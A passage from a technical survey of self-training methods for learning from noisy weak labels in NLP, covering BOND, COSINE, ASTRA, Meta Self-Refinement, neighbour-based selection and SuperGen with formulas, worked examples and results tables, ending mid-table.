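Restarting the student from the original RoBERTa helped with hard labels but hurt with soft ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that hard labels discard a lot of information and restarting makes up for some of it, whereas with soft labels restarting only leaves the student undertrained.

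These scores are probably somewhat too high. *Re-Examine Distantly Supervised NER* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that BOND's released code chooses the final model by its score on the test set. BOND also needs labelled validation data to tune its settings. A later section covers its performance when those labels are noisy. Li and colleagues built a more realistic dataset of livestock traits, such as "tail size", with only 21 validation sentences, and reported that existing methods consistently failed on it.

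### One wrong label, two outcomes

In this hypothetical example, a list of places has led the database to label "Liverpool" a location in the sentence "Liverpool beat Arsenal", where the correct label is "organisation". For simplicity, these are the only two classes, and they are equally common. Squaring the teacher's probabilities turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, so a token passes the 0.9 threshold whenever the teacher's probability for either class exceeds 0.75. The probabilities below are invented, but the soft labels are calculated from them using the formula.

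| Teacher after stage one | Soft label, round one | Used in round one? | Teacher in round two | Soft label, round two | Used in round two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure: location 0.55 | location 0.60 | No | organisation 0.80 | organisation 0.94 | Yes |
| Confidently wrong: location 0.90 | location 0.99 | Yes | location 0.97 | location 0.999 | Yes |

In the first row, the student does not train on "Liverpool" in round one, but it does train on similar sentences in which the teacher has confidently and correctly labelled other clubs. From these it learns to predict "organisation" for "Liverpool" too. Once the student replaces the teacher, its confidence in that label passes the threshold, and the correct label replaces the database's wrong one.

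In the second row, the token passes immediately. The student's probability for "location" starts at 0.90 and its target is 0.99, so training makes it more certain of the mistake. The other sentences still push the student towards "organisation", but every "Liverpool" that the database mislabelled in the same way pushes it towards "location". The next teacher is more confident than the last, and the loss contains no information from outside the model that could show that the teacher is wrong.

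The main objection to BOND is that its threshold helps only if the early-stopped model assigns low confidence to the database's errors. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that it does.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision*, found direct evidence of the problem in COSINE, which also relies on confident predictions. On the Hausa headlines and TREC, a set of questions sorted by type of answer, COSINE's predictions remained inaccurate even at a high confidence threshold. Self-training can also make a model worse. On OntoNotes, where BOND's second stage had gained almost nothing, ordinary self-training lowered the initial model's F1 score from 68.3 to 64.1.

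### Making the labels depend on the student

Zuo, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher*, a group that overlaps with BOND's, changed how the student learns from its labels. Their method, DRIFT, updates the teacher at every step as a running average:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

The teacher produces the pseudo-labels and depends on the student, so a change in the student also changes the labels. Ordinary self-training treats the labels as fixed when it computes the gradient. DRIFT accounts for the change by adding (1 − α) times the gradient of the loss with respect to the teacher's parameters. Zuo and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here, the student) chooses a move by anticipating a follower's response. DRIFT's soft labels use nearly the same formula as BOND's, but DRIFT replaces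 the cut-off with a weight for each example that grows with the label's confidence.

The gains over BOND were small for named entity recognition, between 0.3 and 1.1 points on four datasets. They were larger for sentiment classification, where accuracy rose from 88.4% to 91.6% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 96.2% on Yelp. Without the gradient through the pseudo-labels, IMDB accuracy fell to 86.8%, so the extra term seems to matter there.

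DRIFT uses no clean labels for training, but it uses a validation set for tuning, which contains 2,500 reviews for IMDB. It mainly addresses unstable training. In the Liverpool example, it would still have no outside information that the club is an organisation, so it could make training smoother without correcting the mistake.

### Correcting the teacher with clean labels

Meta Self-Refinement, the method that Zhu and colleagues proposed, does bring in outside information. It judges the teacher by how well a student performs on clean validation data after learning from it. Each training step goes as follows:

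1. A temporary copy of the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's soft labels on a small batch.
2. The method measures the copy's loss on a batch of clean validation examples.
3. It works out how that loss would change if the teacher's parameters changed, and adjusts the teacher to reduce it.
4. It discards the copy and trains the real student on the adjusted teacher's labels, leaving out those with low confidence.

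Suppose the clean validation sentences include football clubs labelled "organisation". If the teacher labels "Liverpool" a location, the copy gets worse at those sentences, so step 3 lowers the teacher's probability for "location", however high it was. Giving the token less weight would remove the bad label without supplying a correct one.

The table reports accuracy, except in the last two rows, which report F1. BOND was not one of the methods compared, all of which started from the same initial teacher.

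| Dataset | Clean validation examples | Initial teacher | COSINE | Meta Self-Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 12,000 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| IMDB | 2,500 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 89.2 |
| Yelp | 3,800 | 89.9 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| TREC | 500 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Yorùbá | 189 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| Hausa | 290 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 59.1 |
| CoNLL03 | 3,250 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 88.4 |
| OntoNotes | 5,000 | 68.3 | 64.6 | 74.6 |

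Meta Self-Refinement did about as well as COSINE when the initial teacher was good, but much better when the teacher was weak, by almost 18 points on CoNLL03.

However, the comparison with COSINE favors Meta Self-Refinement, because COSINE uses the clean labels only to choose settings and a stopping point, while Meta Self-Refinement computes gradients from them, which in effect makes them training data. L2R, an earlier method that uses clean validation data to reweight the training examples, is a fairer comparison. Meta Self-Refinement beat L2R by 11.4 points on TREC and 9.3 on CoNLL03. Zhu and colleagues also found that Meta Self-Refinement still performed well with only 100 validation examples. They did not compare it with a model fine-tuned directly on the validation examples, which is the obvious alternative for anyone who has 3,250 clean sentences.

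### Deciding which rule to trust in context

BOND discards the weak labels after stage one. ASTRA, from Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, keeps the rules throughout and learns when to trust each of them. Its first student trains only on a small set of clean labels, so it does not start out with the rules' errors. The teacher then combines the student's prediction with the labels from every rule that matches the text:

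label = (Σⱼ *a*ⱼ × rule *j*'s label + *a*ₛ × student's prediction + *a*ᵤ × uniform distribution) ÷ *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Each weight *a*ⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on both the rule and the text, whereas Snorkel gives a rule the same weight for every text. Any weight not given to the rules or the student goes to the uniform distribution. If they all get zero weight, the label gives every class the same probability.

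The teacher learns the weights by minimising its cross-entropy on the clean examples plus the entropy of its labels on the unlabelled ones. Entropy is lowest when all the probability is on one class, so the second term rewards giving more weight to sources that agree. Alone, it would do so even when they agree on a wrong label, which the clean examples help to prevent.

One question in TREC was "What was President Lyndon Johnson's reform program called?" The correct class is "entity". Of the four rules that matched the question, two gave "human" (one because of the word "President"), one gave "entity" and one gave "description", so a majority vote would have been wrong. The student predicted "entity". ASTRA gave full weight to the student, the "entity" rule and one of the "human" rules, and no weight to the other two rules, so "entity" won by two to one.

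Karamanolakis and colleagues tested ASTRA on six datasets, using between 68 and 100 clean training labels on five of them and 1,842 on the sixth. On TREC, with 68 clean labels, ASTRA reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for self-training without rules and 66.5% for training on the clean labels alone. Across the six datasets, ASTRA scored an average of 5.4 points higher than self-training without rules. The gain was almost 11 points in finding married couples in news sentences but only 0.2 in detecting spam text messages.

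ASTRA could in principle learn to give less weight to a list of places when labeling sports reports. But it needs several sources of labels to compare, and BOND's database supplies only one label per word.

### Later variations

Other researchers have tried to catch label errors without using clean training labels. *Improving Distantly-Supervised Named Entity Recognition with Self-Collaborative Denoising Learning* (2021) trains two teacher-student pairs that clean each other's labels. *Improving the Robustness of Distantly-Supervised Named Entity Recognition via Uncertainty-Aware Teacher Learning* (2023) also uses two pairs and selects labels by the teacher's estimated uncertainty as well as its confidence. Two networks can catch errors that only one of them makes, but if both have learned that "Liverpool" is a location, neither will correct the other. *Syn2DRE* (2026), a two-pair method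 for finding relations between entities in a document, adds a loss on human-annotated data for this reason.

A single confidence rule for all tokens may also be too crude. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, trained small models on text in which large language models had marked the names. When a model disagreed with a label, they used its confidence to decide whether to drop that token from the loss. On a biomedical dataset where most of the errors were missing names, applying one rule to every disagreement lowered the average F1 score from 69.6 to 64.4, while a rule that applied only to possible missing names raised it to 70.7. On the NoiseBench sentences, a rule for words already marked as names worked best and raised the score from 73.7 to 75.7. An engineer would need to know roughly which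 errors are common before choosing between the two rules, which is hard without checking at least a few labels by hand.

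## COSINE: confidence weights, confidence regularisation and a contrastive loss

Yu and colleagues developed COSINE after BOND in 2020, and four people worked on both. Both methods train a model briefly on weak labels, then on its own predictions. COSINE weights each example by the model's confidence, whereas BOND counts every token that passes its threshold equally. COSINE also adds two terms to the loss, a penalty on overconfident predictions and a contrastive loss that groups examples of the same class together. It handles classification tasks in general, while BOND only labels names.

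### Initial training and soft pseudo-labels

COSINE first fine-tunes RoBERTa on the weak labels with ordinary cross-entropy. On IMDB this stage lasts 160 steps of 16 reviews each, or 2,560 reviews in total. That is about 15% of the reviews the rules labelled, so the model sees few of them more than once. This is the "earlier stopping" mentioned in the first section, and it limits how many of the rules' mistakes the model learns. COSINE does not use the weak labels after this stage.

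The second stage also brings in the examples that no rule matched. At intervals (every 50 steps on IMDB), the model predicts a probability *f*ⱼ for each class *j*, and COSINE turns these into soft pseudo-labels:

*s*ⱼ = (*f*ⱼ² / *q*ⱼ) ÷ Σₖ (*f*ₖ² / *q*ₖ)

This is BOND's formula, except that *q*ⱼ sums the squared probabilities for class *j* over a small batch, while BOND sums the unsquared probabilities over the whole training text. The soft labels and the squaring serve the same purposes as in BOND.

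A small batch gives only a rough estimate of how common each class is. If *q* happens to be three times as large for positive as for negative, a review with a 0.6 probability of being positive gets a soft label with a 0.57 probability of being negative. This does little harm on IMDB, because the next step discards labels that close to even.

### Weights and a threshold

The weight of an example depends on the entropy of its soft label, *H*(*s*) = −Σⱼ *s*ⱼ log *s*ⱼ:

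ω = 1 − *H*(*s*) / log *C*

Entropy lies between 0 and log *C*, where *C* is the number of classes, so the weight runs from 0 when the prediction is spread evenly across the classes to 1 when it is completely certain. COSINE drops examples whose weight falls below a threshold, which was 0.7 on IMDB. The table shows this calculation for two equally common classes.

| Model's prediction | Soft label | Weight | Used at a threshold of 0.7? |
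|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.11 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.38 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.97 | Yes |

A prediction of 0.80 just misses the threshold, and one of 0.81 passes. For the examples that remain, COSINE minimises the average of

ω × Σⱼ *s*ⱼ log(*s*ⱼ / *g*ⱼ)

where *g*ⱼ is the model's current probability for class *j*. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the soft label and is zero when they are equal. Since the soft label stays fixed until the next update, the gradient on each class score is simply ω × (*g*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ).

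The weights have less effect here than they might seem to. Just after an update, a review at 0.95 is close to its target of 0.997, so its gradient is only about 0.05 in size. A review at 0.85 has a lower weight but is further from its target, so its gradient is larger, at about 0.10. In this example, most of the protection comes from the threshold, which removes the least certain reviews.

Neither the weight nor the threshold depends on whether the prediction is correct. If the model wrongly calls the review whose author loved every minute of a supposedly terrible film negative, with a probability of 0.95, the review gets a weight of 0.97. Another review, classified correctly with a probability of 0.85, gets a weight of only 0.80.

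### Why the weights need a penalty

The weights help only if wrong predictions tend to have low confidence. Squaring makes this less likely because, as in the Liverpool example, it raises the targets of the selected examples at each update, whether the predictions are right or wrong. After enough updates, all these predictions would approach a probability of 1, and their examples a weight of 1.

To counter this, COSINE adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the KL divergence from the uniform distribution (probability 1/*C* for every class) to the model's prediction. The penalty's gradient is λ × (*g*ⱼ − 1/*C*), so it pulls each prediction back towards an even spread, and pulls harder the more confident the prediction is.

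The pull is weak because Yu and colleagues set λ to 0.05 or 0.1. In the two-class example with λ = 0.05, the penalty and the pseudo-label balance at a probability of about 0.975, however many times COSINE updates the label. The weight at that point is still 0.99, so the penalty cannot push an established mistake back below the threshold. But it does stop the odds from growing past about 39 to 1, which gives correctly labelled reviews with similar wording a better chance of changing the prediction.

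### The contrastive loss

The contrastive loss acts on the representation, the vector that RoBERTa computes for a text before the classification layer turns it into class probabilities. COSINE takes pairs of examples that passed the threshold and measures the distance *d* between their vectors, which is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of dimensions. The loss for a pair is

- *d*² if both have the same most probable class
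- max(0, 1 − *d*)² if they have different ones.

Two reviews at a distance of 0.5 contribute 0.25 in either case. If their classes match, training reduces the loss by moving them closer together. If the classes differ, training moves them apart until the distance reaches 1, after which the pair contributes nothing. Tight, well-separated groups should make it easier for the classification layer to draw a boundary between the classes. In plots of the TREC questions, the groups were more compact and further apart with this loss than without it.

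The contrastive loss also relies on the pseudo-labels being right, so COSINE uses only confident examples for it. If the model confidently labels a positive review as negative, the loss still moves the review's representation towards those of the negative reviews, which probably makes the mistake harder to undo. The choice of distance measure matters little. Yu and colleagues tried six combinations of distance and similarity measures, and the scores varied by about 1 point on AGNews and 0.3 on MIT-R, a set of restaurant queries.

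The full loss is the weighted KL loss plus the contrastive loss plus λ times the penalty.

### Results on seven datasets

The table compares COSINE with plain fine-tuning of the same RoBERTa model on weak labels and on clean ones. The figures are accuracy on the test set, except for MIT-R, which uses F1, and WiC, which uses the validation set. The task in MIT-R is to mark words in the queries with types such as "amenity". In ChemProt it is to identify how a chemical and a protein in a biomedical sentence are related, and in WiC it is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two plain models COSINE closed.

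| Dataset | Accuracy of the weak labels | Plain, weak labels | After initial training | COSINE | Plain, clean labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 71.5 | 74.9 | 81.8 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94% |
| IMDB | 74.5 | 72.6 | 83.6 | 90.5 | 94.3 | 83% |
| WiC | 58.8 | 59.4 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 75% |
| TREC | 63.8 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 82.6 | 96.7 | 59% |
| AGNews | 83.1 | 82.3 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 58% |
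| MIT-R | 80.7 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 88.5 | 32% |
| ChemProt | 46.5 | 44.8 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 79.7 | 27% |

On Yelp, COSINE came within 1.3 points of a model trained on clean labels, even though more than a quarter of the weak labels were wrong. On IMDB, 11 of the 18 points that COSINE gained came from stopping the initial training early, before any self-training.

Plain fine-tuning is a weak baseline, though. COSINE led the strongest competing method on each dataset by between 0.9 points (ChemProt) and 3.9 points (Yelp). Some of those competing methods were general fine-tuning methods not designed for wrong labels. FreeLB, which makes small adversarial changes to the input during training, reached 88.0% on IMDB. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, reached 92.1% on Yelp.

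Yu and colleagues also estimated that a model trained only on clean labels would need about 750 of them to match COSINE on AGNews, and about 120 on MIT-R.

COSINE can also use clean labels. With WiC's own clean training labels and extra sentence pairs from dictionaries, it scored 73.2% on the WiC test set, 3 points more than RoBERTa without the self-training. Another version also trained on the test sentences and their weak labels, and scored 85.3%, above the human baseline of 80%. The higher score is poor evidence for the method, because the weak labels came from the dictionary WordNet, which partly reveals WiC's correct answers.

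### What each part adds

Yu and colleagues removed parts of COSINE one at a time and in combination.

| Version | AGNews | IMDB | Yelp | MIT-R | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 84.6 | 83.6 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Full COSINE | 87.5 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 76.6 | 82.6 |
| No contrastive loss | 86.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 74.1 | 78.3 |
| No confidence penalty | 85.9 | 89.3 | 94.0 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
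| No reweighting | 86.7 | 87.1 | 93.1 | 74.3 | 79.8 |
| No contrastive loss or penalty | 86.3 | 84.4 | 92.3 | 73.7 | 77.0 |
| None of the three | 86.6 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 86.1 | 89.7 | 93.7 | 73.1 | 71.9 |

(The TREC score after initial training differs slightly from the one in the main results.)

Removing any single part lowered the score on every dataset. On IMDB and Yelp, self-training without the three additions gained less than a point over the initial model, so nearly all of the second stage's benefit there depended on them. On TREC, plain self-training with soft labels gave about half the improvement.

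The three parts can partly replace each other. On Yelp, COSINE still scored 92.3% without the contrastive loss and confidence regularisation, but removing reweighting as well lowered the score to 82.6%. Any one of the three may be enough to stop the worst of the error propagation, which would explain why removing them one at a time makes each look less important than it is.

The AGNews column is harder to interpret, because removing all three parts lowered the score by 0.9 points, while removing only the penalty lowered it by 1.6. Each score is an average of three runs, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

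Soft labels helped most on TREC, where using hard labels instead lowered the score by almost 11 points, probably because the initial model misclassified about a third of the questions.

### How long to train on the weak labels

The length of the initial training has a large effect. On IMDB, the model began to overfit after about 240 steps on weak labels, but with clean labels it was still doing well after 400. Self-training could not repair the damage if it started too late, so Yu and colleagues stopped the initial training at 160 steps.

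By step 240 the model has processed 3,840 reviews, less than a quarter of those with weak labels. It has seen few of them twice, so it can hardly have memorised individual labels. It was more likely learning the rules, including their mistakes, as the earlier comparison of keyword errors with random flips would lead us to expect. Stopping before the model has seen every review twice would therefore work badly for rule-made labels, although it might work well for random errors.

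The threshold and the frequency of pseudo-label updates also worked best at intermediate values. A very high threshold left too few examples to train on. Updating the pseudo-labels too often did not fully suppress the errors, while updating them too rarely meant they did not reflect what the model had since learned.

Across datasets, the best threshold ranged from 0.2 on MIT-R to 0.7 on IMDB, Yelp, ChemProt and WiC, and the best interval between updates ranged from 15 to 250 steps. Yu and colleagues found these values by grid search, which in practice requires clean validation labels. A later section examines this requirement.

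### Random flips on TREC

Yu and colleagues tested COSINE on TREC after randomly changing a share of the labels to another class. COSINE beat the other methods they tried at every noise level, and its accuracy stayed close to that of training on clean labels until about 40% of the labels were wrong.

The rules for TREC get 36% of their labels wrong, slightly less than in the test with random errors. Yet COSINE scored only 82.6% with the rule-made labels, 14 points below training on clean labels. The two tests use the same questions and the same method, so most of this difference probably comes from the kind of error. The paper says COSINE can handle both biased labels from rules and random errors from crowd workers, and it does, but it handles the errors from rules much less well.

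As on AG-News, random flips are easier to handle than you might expect from the noise rate, because they are spread over several classes. Even if 80% of TREC's labels were wrong, the correct label would still be the most common one for each class.

### Why ChemProt gains least

COSINE closed a smaller share of the gap on ChemProt than on any other dataset, and it finished 25 points below training on clean labels. (In absolute terms, AGNews and MIT-R gained fewer points, but they had less to gain.)

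An obvious reason is that fewer than half of the weak labels are right. ChemProt has ten classes, and its 26 rules mostly look for parts of words, so rules for different classes often match the same sentence. In one example, the activation of GAD, an enzyme, is "due to an increase of GAD affinity for its cofactor". The correct relation is "cofactor", and one rule looks for that word. But "activation" and "increase" match the rule for activators, and "affinity" matches the rule for regulators, so a majority vote ends in a three-way tie. After initial training, the model was right on only 51% of the test sentences, so about half of the first pseudo-labels were probably wrong too.

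The formula also gives higher weights for the same entropy when there are more classes, because it divides the entropy by log *C*. Suppose the model splits its probability evenly between two of the ten relations. The weight is 1 − log 2 / log 10 = 0.699, just below the threshold of 0.7 used for ChemProt. If the split is 60 to 40, the weight is 0.71 and the sentence passes. On a two-class task, the same 60 to 40 split would get a weight of 0.03. The threshold therefore does little to remove sentences for which the model divides its probability between two similar relations, such as "activator" and "agonist".

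This leniency cannot be the whole explanation, because self-training still added 17 points on TREC, where the threshold of 0.3 lets through even a prediction split evenly among three of the six classes.

ChemProt is also a hard task. In *Neighborhood-Regularized Self-Training for Learning with Few Labels*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) started from 30 clean labels per class, with no rules, and ran ordinary self-training with confidence-based selection. On Elec, a two-class review dataset, few of the selected pseudo-labels were wrong, and the final model was about as good as one trained on all the clean labels. On ChemProt, the error rate of the selected labels was up to 16% higher, and the final F1 score was more than 25% below that of full supervision. Confidence is evidently a poor guide on ChemProt even when the starting labels are right, though wrong ones surely make it worse.

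### COSINE in the WRENCH benchmark

In a broader test, the WRENCH benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran 83 combinations of label models and classifiers, and a version of COSINE came first on nine of the ten text datasets. Yu co-wrote both the COSINE and WRENCH papers. The exception was CDR, where the task is to link chemicals to the diseases they cause. A label model applied directly to the CDR test sentences scored 69.6 F1, better than any trained classifier, including RoBERTa trained on clean labels.

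The best label model to pair with COSINE varied by dataset, so no single version of COSINE scored best on all of them. The table uses majority-vote labels throughout. Scores are F1 for SMS, Spouse and CDR, and accuracy for the rest.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, weak labels | COSINE | RoBERTa, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.8 | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| Yelp | 89.9 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| YouTube (spam comments) | 96.6 | 97.6 | 95.7 |
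| SMS (spam messages) | 94.2 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| AGNews | 86.9 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| TREC | 66.3 | 78.0 | 96.7 |
| Spouse (married couples) | 18.0 | 40.5 | – |
| CDR | 55.1 | 60.4 | 65.9 |
| SemEval (relations) | 84.0 | 86.2 | 93.2 |
| ChemProt | 56.9 | 59.4 | 87.0 |

COSINE improved on plain fine-tuning on all ten datasets, by 5.6 points on average, or 3.7 without Spouse. But the gains are much smaller than in the original paper. COSINE's advantage fell from 18 points to 2.5 on IMDB, from 21 to 4.3 on Yelp, and from 9.6 to 2.6 on ChemProt. COSINE itself did about as well as before on these datasets, or a little better on ChemProt, so the gains shrank mainly because the baseline was stronger. Zhang and colleagues tuned the plain RoBERTa model and stopped its training according to its validation score, while the original baseline apparently had no such protection against overfitting. Much of COSINE's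 original advantage therefore came from comparing it with a carelessly fine-tuned model.

Zhang and colleagues also objected to the original comparison with Snorkel. The COSINE paper trained its own classifier on majority-vote labels but scored Snorkel's label model without training a classifier on the labels it produced. That made Snorkel look weaker than it is in normal use.

Some of COSINE's remaining gain may come from using more data, since the plain models trained only on examples that at least one rule had labelled, while COSINE also used the rest. Zhang and colleagues take COSINE's success as a reason to train on unlabelled examples. The extra data can explain little of the gain on TREC, where the rules cover about 95% of the questions.

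COSINE also needs a reasonable starting point. On SemEval, one label model produced such poor labels that plain RoBERTa and COSINE both scored only 31.8% when trained on them.

### Selecting examples by their neighbours

An alternative to trusting the model's confidence is to check whether similar examples have the same label. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, did this once, before fine-tuning, and then trained in the ordinary way on the weak labels that passed. Their method uses a measure called the cut statistic:

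1. A pretrained model such as RoBERTa computes a representation of every weakly labelled example.
2. For each example, the method finds the 20 nearest neighbours and adds up the weights of those with a different label. Closer neighbours have larger weights.
3. It compares this total with what one would expect if the labels were random, and divides the difference by the standard deviation.
4. It ranks the examples by the result and keeps those with the lowest scores, meaning the most agreement.

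For example, with two equally common classes and 20 neighbours of equal weight, random labels would produce 10 disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A review whose label differs from those of only 2 neighbours scores −3.6 and is very likely to be kept. A review whose label differs from those of 15 neighbours scores +2.2 and is likely to be removed.

The method's main advantage is that its representations come from a model that has never trained on the weak labels, so it cannot have learned the rules' mistakes. Suppose the model represents the review that mentions "terrible" but praises the film similarly to other enthusiastic reviews. Most of these have positive labels, so the review's negative label stands out, even if a fine-tuned model would confidently repeat it. The method fails if the neighbours are mislabelled in the same way, as most headlines in the Hausa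 class "Nigeria" were.

Lang and colleagues tested this on seven text datasets with five label models and two classifiers, 70 combinations in all. Selecting a subset improved the average accuracy in 61 of them, and the mean gain was 3.65 points. They used clean validation labels to decide how much of the data to keep, and 100 labels were enough. Keeping 60% of the data in every combination instead gave a median gain of 1.7 points.

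With majority-vote labels and RoBERTa, COSINE's average over the seven datasets was only slightly higher than neighbour selection's (84.5% against 84.3%), although COSINE trains for several rounds and also uses the unlabelled examples. The differences on individual datasets were sometimes much larger. Lang and colleagues report in their appendix that neighbour selection was 6 points better on SemEval and COSINE was 5 points better on TREC.

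On ChemProt, COSINE and neighbour selection performed almost equally with majority-vote labels, but neighbour selection led by 3.6 to 10.7 points with each of the other four label models. This fits the idea that confidence is a poor guide on ChemProt. However, neighbour selection's advantage is not reliable, because COSINE did better with three of the five label models when BERT replaced RoBERTa.

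Selection works better when the neighbours are found with better representations. On CDR, finding them with a model pretrained on biomedical text raised a BERT classifier's F1 score from 59.6 to 61.1, compared with 58.2 without any selection. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 87.2% when Lang and colleagues found neighbours with a BERT model already trained on clean sentiment labels from another dataset. This gain is larger than most denoising methods provide, but it requires clean labels for a closely related task.

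An example's neighbours could also be used to replace its label, not just to flag it as suspicious. Lang and colleagues tried this on Yelp by giving the most suspicious reviews the majority label of their neighbours, but it mostly failed to make the training labels more accurate. Rules tend to mislabel borderline examples, whose neighbours are often borderline and mislabelled too, so dropping suspicious examples is safer than relabelling them.

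During self-training, Xu and colleagues compare the model's prediction for each unlabelled example with the clean labels of its nearest neighbours. They favour examples whose prediction matches those labels and whose neighbours agree with each other, and they average this score over successive rounds so that a high score in one round is not enough. On four text datasets, their method beat the strongest other self-training method by 1.83% on average. Unlike COSINE, it needs some clean training labels.

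Lang and colleagues suggest replacing COSINE's confidence weights with neighbour agreement in each round, which would be easy to do. They tested such a combination only with ASTRA, which learns when to trust each rule. With the smallest of three sets of clean labels, neighbour agreement raised ASTRA's accuracy from 82.7% to 91.1% on SemEval and from 65.6% to 67.4% on TREC. With the largest set, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on SemEval but fell by about 1 point on TREC.

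## SuperGen: averaging predictions over training time

COSINE takes each pseudo-label from the model's prediction at a single moment. If the model has classified a review as positive for most of training but switches to negative just before COSINE updates its pseudo-labels, COSINE trains on "negative". Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the model's predictions on each example, so earlier predictions can outweigh a recently learned mistake. SuperGen, a 2022 method, uses these averages to train classifiers on text that a language model has generated for each class.

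### The running average

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, introduced the technique for image classifiers with few labels. After every epoch they updated a stored average *Z* for each image:

*Z* ← α*Z* + (1 − α)*z*

Here *z* holds the network's latest class probabilities, and α, the momentum, controls how slowly old predictions fade. With their value of 0.6, the latest epoch counts for 40% of the average, the previous epoch for 24% and the one before that for 14%.

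*Z* starts at zero, so its first values are too small. If the network gives a class a probability of 0.9 in the first epoch, *Z* is only 0.36. Dividing *Z* by 1 − αᵗ, where *t* is the number of updates so far, corrects this. In this example, 0.36 ÷ 0.4 = 0.9.

The loss is the sum of ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled images and a second term on all images. The second term is the squared difference between the current prediction and the corrected average, multiplied by a weight. Laine and Aila raised this weight slowly from zero over the first 80 of 300 epochs, because when it rose too fast, the network easily got stuck in a state where it did not classify the images meaningfully.

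Averaging helps because a network's predictions vary for reasons unrelated to an image's class. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and Laine and Aila also shifted the images at random. Each epoch's prediction therefore comes from a slightly different network, and the average resembles a vote among them. On photographs of house numbers with 500 labels, the error rate fell from 31.6% with ordinary training to 5.1% with averaging.

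Laine and Aila also replaced some of the house-number labels with random digits. With ordinary training, accuracy fell even when only a small share of the labels was random. With temporal ensembling, it hardly fell when half of the labels were random, and it stayed above 90% when 80% were.

The last result is less surprising than it looks, because the correct label was still the most common one, as with the random flips on AG-News. A random digit is right one time in ten, so 80% random labels means 72% wrong labels. That leaves 28% correct, against 8% for each wrong digit. Brown, Schifferer and DiPietro (2021) make the same point about random and wrong labels in many image experiments in *Robust Temporal Ensembling for Learning with Noisy Labels*. Laine and Aila think the penalty draws similar images into clusters, and the surplus of correct labels then gives each cluster the right class.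 They also made the penalty ten times as heavy in the runs with at least 50% random labels, which an engineer could do only with some idea of how noisy the labels were.

### How SuperGen makes its training data

*Generating Training Data with Language Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses no text from the task, labelled or unlabelled. SuperGen prompts CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, with "Rating: 1.0" to generate a film review, then labels the review negative. Unlike a labelling function, which labels existing text, SuperGen chooses the label first and generates text to match it.

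In MNLI, one of the harder tasks, the classifier must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). SuperGen takes the first sentence from Wikipedia, adds a phrase that suits the class, and has CTRL write the second sentence. "In other words" should produce a sentence that follows from the first, and "Furthermore" should produce a neutral one.

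The continuation does not always match its label. After a sentence naming the cast of a production, "In other words" led to the claim that many of the cast members were not in the original Broadway cast. The first sentence doesn't support that claim, so the label is wrong. Every text in a class comes from the same prompt, so a poorly chosen phrase could cause the same kind of error in many of them.

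For most tasks, CTRL generates at least 25,000 texts per class. SuperGen ranks them by average log probability per token and keeps the top ones, 6,000 in total, as the training set. It then fine-tunes COCO-LM, a BERT-style encoder with 367 million parameters.

### Three protections during fine-tuning

The first protection is label smoothing, which spreads 15% of the target probability evenly over all the classes. With two classes, the labelled class gets a target of 0.925 instead of 1, so training stops pushing the prediction up once it reaches that level. Smoothing does little to reduce the effect of a wrong label on training. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1, the gradient is 0.825 in size with smoothing and 0.9 without it.

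The other two protections use the running average, which SuperGen updates every 100 steps with a momentum of 0.8. SuperGen adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the KL divergence between the average and the current prediction. It raises λ from about 0.2 after the first update to 10 after the tenth. Training lasts only 1,125 steps, so λ reaches its maximum near the end.

SuperGen also uses the average to filter the training set, keeping an example only if the average gives its label a probability above 0.8. It checks all 6,000 examples again at each update, so a dropped example can return.

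The timing of the first update helps limit the effect of memorised labels. At 16 examples per step, the model has trained on at most 1,600 examples by step 100. For most of the rest, the model makes its first recorded prediction before it has trained on the example's label, so it cannot have memorised that label.

### A late error and an early one

Suppose CTRL writes an enthusiastic review after "Rating: 1.0", so the label "negative" is wrong. The table shows two invented series of predictions for that label and their averages.

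| Update | Late error: latest probability of "negative" | Late error: average | Early error: latest probability of "negative" | Early error: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

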